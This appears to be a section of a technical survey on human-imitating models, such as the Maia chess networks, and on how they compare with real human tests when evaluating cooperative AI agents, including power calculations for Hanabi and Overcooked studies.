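Chess is normally competitive, but it has more detailed records of how people differ than any other game. The website Lichess has published more than a billion games, each with both players' ratings. A rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. The average rating on Lichess is about 1525, and roughly one player in ten is above 2000.

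In Hanabi, even the weakest skill setting was an average clone improved by search. In chess, researchers can fit a proxy to people who actually play at a given strength, and sometimes to a single player.

### Nine networks for nine rating bands

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that imitate players rated from the 1100s to the 1900s. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band. Maia's design comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but Maia is trained to predict the move a person made. Its input also includes the previous twelve half-moves (a half-move is one player's move), which adds about three percentage points to its accuracy.

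The researchers tested the networks on 10,000 other games per band. They left out the first ten half-moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. For comparison, they weakened two ordinary engines in the usual ways, by limiting how many half-moves ahead Stockfish could look and by using versions of Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, from earlier in its training.

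| Model | Highest action-prediction accuracy | Band where it was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200s |
| Maia 1300 | 51.8% | 1400s |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700s |
| Maia 1700 | 52.7% | 1800s |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900s |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100s |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, 1 half-move ahead | 39.1% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, 5 half-moves ahead | 35.4% | 1900s |
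| Stockfish, 15 half-moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900s |

Every version of Stockfish, including the most weakened, predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. A weakened engine can therefore lose as often as a beginner without making a beginner's mistakes. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the rating band it was trained on. Even in the worst mismatch, with Maia 1900 predicting the moves of players rated in the 1100s, accuracy was 46%, as high as any ordinary engine's best result.

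Maia chooses its move without looking ahead. Adding even a small search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by five to ten percentage points, presumably because search finds replies that people at these levels overlook.

Most of the networks in the table were best at predicting players slightly stronger than those they had learned from. One reason may be that stronger players are easier to predict. Another is the majority-vote effect described for Hanabi, which removes mistakes that only a few players in a band make.

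Some mistakes are common enough to predict. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as making a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Given the position, the players' ratings and the clock, the network was right 71.7% of the time on a test set where guessing would score 50%.

### One model for every rating

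Because the nine networks were trained separately, their predictions can vary erratically from one rating band to the next. The 1300 network might choose the wrong move in a position that the 1200 and 1400 networks get right, although people rarely improve so unevenly. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one model that takes both players' ratings as input, grouped into 11 categories. The model was trained on 169 million games, including many between players of unequal strength.

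Maia-2 averaged 53.25% over three broad skill groups, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia network. That comparison overstates Maia-2's advantage, because a researcher using the older networks would pick a different one for each group. The best choices average about 52.4%, so the gain is less than one percentage point.

The improvement in consistency is larger. Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of test positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Changing the player's own rating altered up to 22% of Maia-2's predicted moves, whereas Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 disagreed on 35%. Part of that disagreement may have been training noise rather than a difference in skill, although the two figures come from different sets of positions.

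When Lichess users challenged their bots, Tang and colleagues randomly assigned them to play either Maia or Maia-2. Of those assigned to Maia-2, 41.2% asked for a rematch, compared with 40.3% for Maia. People were about equally willing to play either model again, but this doesn't show that either one resembled a person.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) presented Maia-3, which scored 57.1% on 884,049 positions from fast games. On the same positions, Maia-2 scored 52.0% and the original Maia network nearest to each player's rating scored 51.6%. The previous best model, Allie, scored 55.9% with more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3.

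Maia-2 takes only the current board as input, while Maia-3 also takes the seven before it. The earlier boards substantially improved move prediction, which suggests that people's moves depend on plans they have already begun. Using 31 earlier boards brought no significant further gain. One game may reveal little about a player's lasting habits, or the network may be unable to extract that information.

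### Models of single players

Two people with the same rating may play quite differently. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Maia 1900 separately on the games of each of 400 players. The benefit depended heavily on how many recorded games the player had.

| Games on record | Nearest Maia | Personal model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
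| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

The model probably overfitted when trained on 1,000 games, and a clear gain required 5,000. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing that many games would take about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it.

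The Maia4All method needs about 20 games. It first trains Maia-2 on a varied set of players with long records and learns a list of numbers describing each one. For a newcomer, a second network finds the most similar players in this set and averages their numbers. Training then adjusts only this average to fit the newcomer's games. With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.2%, about the same gain the older method achieved with 5,000. With 500 games, it reached 53.7%.

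Some of this gain may not come from fitting the individual player. The published Maia-2 was trained on medium-paced games, while Tang and colleagues trained and tested Maia4All on faster ones. If they started from the published Maia-2, training on anyone's fast games could have produced part of the gain. A fair control would give the retrained model a description of an average player at the newcomer's rating.

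The personal models can also identify players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 models on an unnamed player's games and picked the one that predicted the most moves correctly. Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

| Games available | All moves | Without the first 10 half-moves | Without the first 30 half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
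| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Much of what identifies a player is in the opening, although starting the comparison later in the game also leaves fewer moves to compare. Blunders alone identified the player 98.9% of the time, so people differ in their mistakes as well as their preferred openings. Maia4All picked the right player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, using about 20 games.

The models can identify players without being near-perfect copies of them. Suppose a player's own model predicts 55% of their moves and another player's model predicts 50%. Over 100 games, or about 4,000 moves, the models would get about 2,200 and 2,000 right. If the moves are independent, each count has a standard deviation of about 32, so the player's own model will almost certainly predict more moves correctly, even though it gets 45% of them wrong.

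Accuracy may also be a poor measure of style. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, which raised average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They also measured the distance between each player's mix of moves and the model's, where 0 means the mixes are identical. Personal tuning reduced this distance from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding search reduced it to 0.101, but accuracy fell to 26.3%.

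A proxy can therefore make the right mix of moves but often make them in the wrong positions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that search may simply smooth the distribution. The distance would be a useful second check on a test partner, but a teammate also has to respond to the position on the board.

### Two ways to share a game of chess

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues used Maia to test whether strong engines can cooperate with weaker players. They turned chess into a contest between two teams, each made up of a strong engine and a copy of Maia 1100.

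In the first variant, Stochastic Tag Team, a coin toss before each move decides which teammate makes it, and teammates cannot consult. In the second, Hand and Brain, the strong engine is the "brain" and names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia is the "hand" and chooses a move with a piece of that type. People also play Hand and Brain, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he often picks weaker moves because they suit a weaker partner.

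The researchers built three candidate agents:

- **Tree** uses Maia's own predictions and evaluations to search ahead, so it explores the continuations that Maia considers likely.
- **Expector** has a model of the other players and a strong engine to evaluate positions. In Tag Team, it averages over who might make the next two half-moves. In Hand and Brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
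- **Attuned** is Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each candidate and its Maia played against Leela and another Maia. A draw counts as half a win, so a score of 50% means the teams are equal. The last column shows how the candidates did against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Candidate agent | Tag Team | Hand and Brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
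| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14.0% (Tag Team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | about 56% | 12.5% (Tag Team version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three candidates were better teammates than Leela, despite being much weaker players. Their weakness alone doesn't explain this, since a team with a second Maia in place of the strong engine lost badly.

### Why the weaker engine made the better teammate

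Leela chooses each move as if it will also make all the later ones. Suppose its top-ranked move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if Leela makes the team's next move, but only 40% if Maia does, because Maia usually misses the one good follow-up. A quieter move gives 70% and 60%. If a coin toss decides which of them moves next, the top-ranked move wins 60% of the time on average and the quieter move 65%, so the move that is weaker in ordinary chess is better for the team.

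The recorded games show this tradeoff. In Tag Team, Expector's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's Maia lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia lost 4.21. The gap between the two Maias was four times the gap between Expector and Leela.

Only part of Expector's advantage comes from cooperation, because it can widen the gap between the two Maias either by helping its own or by setting traps for the opposing one. Hamade and colleagues tested one version that planned only for the opponents' next move and another that planned only to help its partner. The trapping version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57.0%.

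In Hand and Brain, too, a high team score can reflect skill at exploiting a weak opponent as much as skill at supporting a weak partner. Tree's choice of piece did not improve its Maia partner's moves on average. But when Tree steered Maia to a different piece, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same.

### How much depends on knowing the partner

In the main results, each candidate was designed with Maia 1100 and then tested with the same network, a weakness that the Overcooked researchers tried to avoid. Hamade and colleagues also tried Tag Team games with other partners, and Expector had these results.

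| Partner in the test | Model of the partner inside Expector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1100 | 66.5% |
| Maia 1900 | Maia 1100 | 53.0% |
| Models of 23 single players | Maia nearest in rating | 53.3% (median) |
| Stockfish, weakened to Maia 1100's strength | Maia 1100 | 44.0% |

With the single-player models as partners, Expector's team won significantly more than half the points in 18 of the 23 cases, so a general model of players at a certain level was useful even when it didn't match the partner exactly. But Expector lost most of its advantage over Leela, and it did worse than Leela when partnered with the weakened Stockfish. The weakened Stockfish was as strong as Maia 1100 but made different moves, so matching a partner's strength was not enough.

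For two of the single players, the researchers also gave Expector the player's own model. Its score rose from 57% to 68% with one and from 53% to 66.5% with the other. Personal tuning adds only a few points of action-prediction accuracy, but here it raised the team score by more than ten points. This probably overstates the value of knowing a real person, because Expector's test partner was the same model it had been given, including any errors the model makes that the person wouldn't.

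No people took part in these experiments, and Hamade and colleagues name tests with human players as a natural next step. Even the 53.3% may be too high, because the single-player models started as Maia networks and so may share faults with the model used to prepare the candidate, as the related clones in Overcooked may.

Maia's training data also differs from the task. One person made all the moves for a side in those games, so they contain no examples of a player taking over from a teammate and trying to work out the teammate's plan. In Hand and Brain, a person who hears "knight" can try to infer which knight move the brain had in mind. Maia only limits its choice to knight moves and picks among them in its usual proportions. The brain's call could work much like a hint in Hanabi, but Maia cannot learn to interpret it that way from ordinary chess games.

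### Reactions to a particular opponent

A rating measures how strong a player is but not how they respond to someone they know. Changing the opponent's rating alters at most 6% of Maia-2's moves, and the model has no information about the opponent's style.

Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested whether models of individual players can predict what happens when those players meet. He fitted models to eight grandmasters, including Carlsen and Nakamura, using only their games against players outside the group. He had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight. One method gave each player a learned description in place of a rating. The other reranked the five most likely moves from a general model of elite players.

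The table gives the distance between simulated and real games, from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no overlap). Small samples of real games produce some distance even when a model is exactly right, and the last column estimates this distance.

| Method and measure | General model for both | Personal models for both | Expected from small samples, personal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned description, results | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.107 |
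| Learned description, openings | 0.554 | 0.537 | 0.381 |
| Adjusted ranking, results | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.105 |
| Adjusted ranking, openings | 0.555 | 0.437 | 0.319 |

The second method succeeded most clearly in openings. Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players, and the correct assignment matched the real openings best. Up to half of the improvement may arise because the personal models' openings are easier to estimate from few games. The remaining distance from the real openings could reflect poor models of the individuals or habits specific to a pair of players, such as avoiding an opening that a rival knows well, but the experiment cannot separate these causes.

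Reactions to a new AI teammate should be harder still to predict, since these grandmasters' records at least contain many other elite opponents.

### A low rating is not a beginner's mind

Maia-2's rating input reflects differences between people at different levels, not changes in one person over time, although Tang and colleagues present the model as capturing how people improve. Raising the input from 1100 to 1500 produces the moves of a stronger group, but it doesn't show what a particular 1100 player would learn from a game or which mistakes that player would stop making first.

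*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines how the rating input affects Maia-2 internally. The researchers chose positions where the model blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. They then used simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, and this hardly varied with the rating, so at low ratings the model still encoded the threats it failed to act on.

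Retraining only the last layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move, raised the share of best moves in these positions from 14.4% to 82.8% at ratings below 1200. This shows that the internal activity already contained most of the information needed for the better move. Because the retraining used the best moves as its targets, the result does not show how Maia-2 normally produces weak play.

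A real beginner may make the same blunder as Maia-2 because they have never learned to see the threat. This difference in cause hardly matters if a candidate agent only has to cope with the blunder, but it matters a great deal if the agent is meant to teach, because a useful explanation depends on what the learner doesn't know. Matching a beginner's moves is therefore not enough to make Maia-2 a good stand-in for a pupil.

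## Testing with people: cost, precision and what only people can report

A test with real people has no proxy error but still has sampling error, because another group of players, or the same group with different cards, would have produced different averages. In a small study, this error can be larger than the difference between the agents. Hu and colleagues reported their 2022 games with expert Hanabi players in enough detail to calculate it. The experts averaged 21.21 points over 111 games with the plain best response and 22.23 over 113 with piKL3.

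### How many games a one-point difference takes

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of single scores divided by the square root of the number of games. The reported standard errors of 0.59 and 0.52 therefore imply standard deviations of 0.59 × √111 ≈ 6.2 points and 0.52 × √113 ≈ 5.5 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

√(0.59² + 0.52²) ≈ 0.79

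so the observed lead of 1.02 points is only 1.3 standard errors.

Hu and colleagues report p = 0.097 for this lead, which matches a one-sided test of whether piKL3 is better. A two-sided test, which allows for either agent being better, gives about 0.19. The reported p = 0.058 for perfect games is also one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.12. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that piKL3 would do better with experts, but the evidence is weaker than a reader used to two-sided tests would assume.

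To have an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each agent would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6.2² + 5.5²) / 1² ≈ 540 games.

The experiment had about a fifth of that, so it had roughly a 25% chance of detecting such a difference. It could reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 points or more.

At 60 cents a point, an expert game cost about $13. The researchers paid about $2,900 for the games played, and 540 games per agent would have cost about $14,000. With at most 20 games each, they would have needed at least 54 experts. Testing with ordinary players takes more games, because they lose more often and their scores vary more. The same calculation for the 56 testers in the first experiment gives about 1,400 games per agent. Each tester played one game with each agent and received a gift card worth $40 or $80, so the gift cards alone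 would cost more than $50,000. Hu and colleagues say it was also difficult to find enough people "with good intent" and to arrange the anonymous matches.

Testing with people is much cheaper in Overcooked than in Hanabi. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports paying 73 people $11 each for a session with a median length of 34 minutes. Each person played six short games, for less than $2 a game. The financial case for a proxy is therefore stronger in Hanabi.

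All these figures treat the games as independent, but the expert games were not. The 224 games may have come from as few as 12 people. Since the experts alternated between the agents, differences in general skill largely cancel out, which may make the comparison somewhat more precise than the calculation suggests. But some experts may suit one agent better than the other, and more games with the same people do not average that out. If these lasting differences in fit account for a tenth of the variance in scores, and each expert plays ten games with each agent, the variance of the difference is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, which raises the standard error from 0.79 to about 1.1.

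### When a biased proxy beats a small human test

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge gives each candidate 1,000 games with its hosted proxies. If individual game scores have a standard deviation of 6, the standard error is 6/√1000 ≈ 0.19 for a candidate's average and about 0.27 for the difference between two candidates, which is a third of the error in the expert games.

The proxy also introduces an error that does not shrink with more games. When comparing agents A and B, this is b = e(A) − e(B), the error in the proxy's estimate of the difference between them. With 1,000 games per agent, the total error is typically √(b² + 0.27²) points, compared with 0.79 for the human test, so the proxy is more accurate when |b| is below about 0.74. With unlimited proxy games, that limit rises to 0.79.

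The table assumes that people really do score one point more with the better agent, and that the proxy's error counts against that agent.

| Test | Typical error in the difference | Chance that the better agent comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| People, about 110 games per agent | 0.79 | 90% |
| Proxy, b = 0 | 0.27 | over 99.9% |
| Proxy, b = 0.5 | 0.57 | 97% |
| Proxy, b = 0.75 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Proxy, b = 1 | 1.04 | 50% |
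| Proxy, b = 1.5 | 1.52 | 3% |

A moderately biased proxy can be more reliable than a small human test, but it becomes far less reliable once its bias exceeds the real difference between the agents. The human test, with a hundred or so games, is moderately reliable in every case.

Nobody knows b in advance. Measuring it requires a human test of the same two agents, and the noise in that test makes the estimate of b noisy too. After 110 expert games per agent, a researcher could not distinguish a bias of zero from one of 1.5 points. For a single comparison, showing that the proxy is good enough therefore takes more human games than comparing the agents directly with people. The proxy saves money only if its measured errors carry over to many similar agents, and the ranking reversals in Overcooked show that those errors can be large.

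A precise proxy can also make a false difference look certain. If people score equally well with two agents but b is 0.79, 1,000 games per agent with the proxy will show a lead of about three standard errors. Off-Belief Learning's 1.6-point lead on the challenge's leaderboard is about six standard errors, but that doesn't show whether Off-Belief Learning would also lead with people.

Social scientists have met the same problem when using language models in place of survey participants. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison with 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Hullman and colleagues explain that good average prediction is not enough, because if a model's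 errors are related to the thing being compared, the estimated effect will be wrong even when the errors are small. In one simulation they describe, 90% accurate labels led to estimates that were off by about 30%. For a human proxy, the thing being compared is the candidate agent, and b measures the errors that vary with it.

### Equal scores, different opinions

More games do not help if the score leaves out something that matters. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked 29 people what they thought of two agents, the learned Other-Play agent and SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which, and the order was balanced across participants. Sessions took up to two and a half hours, and participants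 received a $10 gift card.

Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). But when participants compared the two agents directly at the end, they preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which they would rather play with. Opinion was split on the eighth, mental workload. Some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it. After it failed to act on several hints, one participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

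The study found no significant difference in scores between the agents, but it could easily have missed a difference of a point or more. With 87 games per agent and a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points. Even so, a missed scoring advantage for SmartBot is unlikely to explain why people preferred it. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

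The dislike came mainly from experienced players. The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play more harshly than the 10 novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner prevents this.

A human proxy can't report an opinion of its partner, so a test with one would have rated these two agents as roughly equal. It may also fail to reproduce how people act on their opinions. Hu and colleagues warn that a person who has stopped trusting a partner may stop giving it hints or leave the game. A proxy can imitate this only if games in which people lost patience with a partner were recorded and kept in the training data.

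### Predicting opinions without asking people

If some measurable property of an agent predicted what people would think of it, researchers could test for that property in simulation. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. They had Hanabi agents play with each other and measured their scores and several features of their behaviour. Then 241 people each played with two agents from a set of eight, with one practice game and three more games per agent. Participants rated both agents on six statements, covering topics such as trust and predictability, and the researchers added up the answers to get a teamwork rating for each agent.

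The table gives the correlation of several measures with this rating. One of the eight agents made random legal moves, and the last column excludes it.

| Measure | All agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Score with other kinds of AI agent | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.086 | 0.301 |
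| How closely one player's action is linked to the partner's next action | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |

A correlation of 0.203 means that the score with people accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Including the random agent raises this to only 12%. This supports the main finding from 2021, that people do not judge a partner mainly by the result.

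The stronger correlations for some of the other measures are less reliable than they look. Each measure has one value per agent, so without the random agent it has only seven values, however many people gave ratings. Three of those seven agents are versions of Off-Belief Learning, which received some of the highest ratings and had the most varied actions. The correlation between ratings and variety may therefore largely reflect a preference for Off-Belief Learning, which differs from the other agents in many ways. Including the random agent reverses the sign of this correlation.

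The result for discards has a similar weakness. Siu and colleagues calculate that a one-percentage-point rise in discarding known playable cards lowers the rating by nine points. But no agent except the random one did this in more than 0.5% of its actions, so the estimate extends beyond the data. Participants could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable, which provides more direct evidence. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent already showed that the card would not fit.

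Researchers could use the same button and ratings to examine human proxies, for example in the test with live partners that Dizdarević and colleagues left to future work. Siu and colleagues could not include agents that imitate people, such as Clone Bot, because their developers had not released them.

### Who plays, who learns and who leaves

The two studies by Siu and colleagues produced different results, which shows how much the choice of participants matters. In 2021, participants clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, but in 2025 the two agents received similar teamwork ratings. The 2021 group was skewed towards experienced players, who were the ones who disliked Other-Play. The 2025 group came mostly from a university laboratory's volunteer pool, which draws on the surrounding city. A preference held mainly by experts would fade in a less expert group, but the studies also asked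 different questions, so recruitment may not be the whole explanation.

Many human tests rely on students and other young adults. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) reports an Overcooked study with 36 people aged 18 to 31 from one university, most of whom did not know the game. Wang and colleagues tested their agent CooT with 27 men and 9 women. The participants in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* were recruited through the site Prolific and were aged 19 to 72, with a median of 28.5. Human tests therefore also leave out parts of the population. An average over 36 students may represent the wider public less well than a clone trained on many thousands of online games.

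People also change during a test. Siu and colleagues (2021) estimate that scores rose by about 5.3 points from the first set of three games to the second, as participants learned. That is five times the difference between the two agents in Hu and colleagues' expert games. Randomising or balancing the order of the agents stops this learning from favouring one agent on average, but participants still meet the second agent as more practised players, possibly with habits picked up from the first. Only the first game with the first agent cleanly tests how an agent does with a person who has never played with AI.

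Some participants never finish. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports that 678 of the 3,249 people who joined an online bargaining game dropped out because they timed out, failed a quiz or chose to leave. Another 233 left before the last round, 149 of them because someone else in their group had left. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), 366 people entered an online cooperation game and 236 remained in the final sample. Losses should be smaller when one person plays with an agent, since no other human can end the game by leaving.

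Drop-out biases a comparison when people leave because of the agent. Suppose a fifth of players get on badly with an agent and would average 5 points, while the rest average 20, so the true average is 17. If half of the badly matched players quit and the researchers drop their games, the measured average rises to 18.3. Driving people away has raised the agent's score by 1.3 points, more than the difference that a study would need 540 games per agent to detect.

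Researchers also exclude some participants from their analysis. For an Overcooked study in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), two of the authors reviewed the recordings and excluded three of the 71 players, who either took no part in cooperation or had missing data. Excluding so few players probably has little effect, but in the original Overcooked study, whether one result was significant depended on which players were excluded.

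### Twenty members of a board game club

Small human tests can still detect large differences between agents. In Hu and colleagues' 2020 test, 20 board game club members averaged 15.75 with Other-Play and 9.15 with the self-play agent (standard errors 1.23 and 1.18). To control for luck with the cards, the researchers gave each deck to two people, one for each agent. Other-Play scored higher on 15 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three (p = 0.004).

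The standard errors imply standard deviations of about 5.4 points, similar to those in the expert games. At that spread, about 11 games per agent would be enough to detect a difference of 6.6 points with 80% power. For a gap this large, using a proxy saves little beyond the effort of recruiting a few players.

The study is weaker evidence of how large the gap is in general, with a rough 95% range of 3 to 10 points. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts, and all came from one club. Hu and colleagues also tested only one trained model per method, chosen by cross-play score, so a different training run might have done better or worse with the same people.

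Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the 20 players have already played with both agents. A later group would have its own conventions and might play under the other scoring rule. The design can also be misread, as when Siu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the study had used only two decks, although the paper reports comparisons on 20. A hosted proxy avoids most of these problems, because researchers can pair it with a new candidate years later under the same conditions, and it has no memory of earlier ones.

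### Screening with proxies and confirming with people

The simplest way to combine proxies with human testing is to use the proxies to choose which agents people will play with. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, recommend simulated people for rapid design work and real participants for systems close to deployment. They doubt that current language-model simulations capture fatigue, emotion or the full variety of users, so they would still run the final test with real people.

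Testing ten Hanabi agents with experts at 540 games each would take 5,400 games and about $70,000 in payments. Testing only the two that do best with the proxy would take 1,080 games and about $14,000. To catch agents that the proxy wrongly rejects, researchers could also have people play with one or two rejected agents chosen at random. If people do well with them, the proxy screen is too strict or biased.

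Proxies can also improve the design of the human test. Hullman and colleagues describe researchers who simulate a planned study to find flaws and choose the most informative version. For a game, a proxy could identify decks or starting positions in which two candidate agents act differently. People could then spend their limited time on those, although the result would no longer estimate the average difference between the agents over ordinary games.

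A more ambitious method uses human games to correct the proxy's average. Hullman and colleagues call it statistical calibration. In Hanabi, the proxy would play a large number of decks with the candidate, and people would play some of the same decks. The estimate is then

average proxy score on all decks + average of (human score − proxy score) on the shared decks.

The second term removes the proxy's bias if the shared decks are a random sample and the participants represent the people of interest. It still depends on a limited number of human games, so the gain in precision depends on how well the proxy's score on a deck predicts the human score on it. If the two scores have correlation ρ and the researcher weights the proxy scores optimally, the number of human games needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 540 games per agent to 405, while one of 0.3 would reduce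 it only to about 490.

Those savings are modest and may be hard to achieve, because a Hanabi score depends on whether someone makes a fatal mistake as well as on the deck. In a standard Overcooked layout, every game starts the same way, so proxy and human games can't be matched by deck and there is little to gain. A proxy fitted to each participant could make proxy scores track human scores, but it would need records of that person's play. Calibration makes a biased proxy safe to use, but a small human sample still limits precision.

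### A planned test of whether rankings carry over

None of these designs shows how often rankings from simulated partners hold with people in general. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a plan to test this with 100 participants in a spacecraft-landing game. One partner fires the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. When the paper appeared in October 2026, the study had ethical approval but had not taken place.

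The simulated partners are agents trained with human-like limits, including reaction delays of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds and a reduced ability to notice small changes in speed and tilt. They are not human proxies, because they were not fitted to records of human play. In a pilot, 20 people played alone, and the researchers compared 22 features of their play with those of the agents. The distance between people and the constrained agents was 4.12, compared with 7.41 for agents without the limits and 1.19 between two random halves of the human group. The constrained agents' average scores still varied far less than the participants' did, with a standard deviation of 50 points compared with 211.

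In the main study, each person will play 20 rounds alone, 20 with each of four types of agent, and 20 more alone. The two solo blocks will help to show how much people improve during the session. Simmons and colleagues will use ten separately trained agents of each type, and each will meet ten participants. Their model of the average score of person i with agent type j is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + βⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼₖ + εᵢⱼ

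where βⱼ is the effect of the agent type, uᵢ is the person's general skill, vⱼₖ is the luck of the training run that produced agent k, and εᵢⱼ is what remains. This separates two sources of variation that the Other-Play study could not, since it had one trained model per method and one game per person with each.

The simulations offer few clear predictions to test with people. The clearest is that agents that learned together from scratch will score lowest. They averaged 227.7 across all simulated partners, compared with 250.8 for agents trained with constrained partners and 251.7 and 244.4 for two population-based methods. The last three are statistically indistinguishable when compared on equal terms. With 100 people, the study would have 80% power to detect a real difference of 5 points between any two of those three only if the standard deviation of that difference across people were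 below about 18 points, before accounting for random variation between training runs.

Simmons and colleagues also expect their method to outperform the other three in tests with people. If it does, the tests with simulated partners will have failed to show an advantage that people can see.
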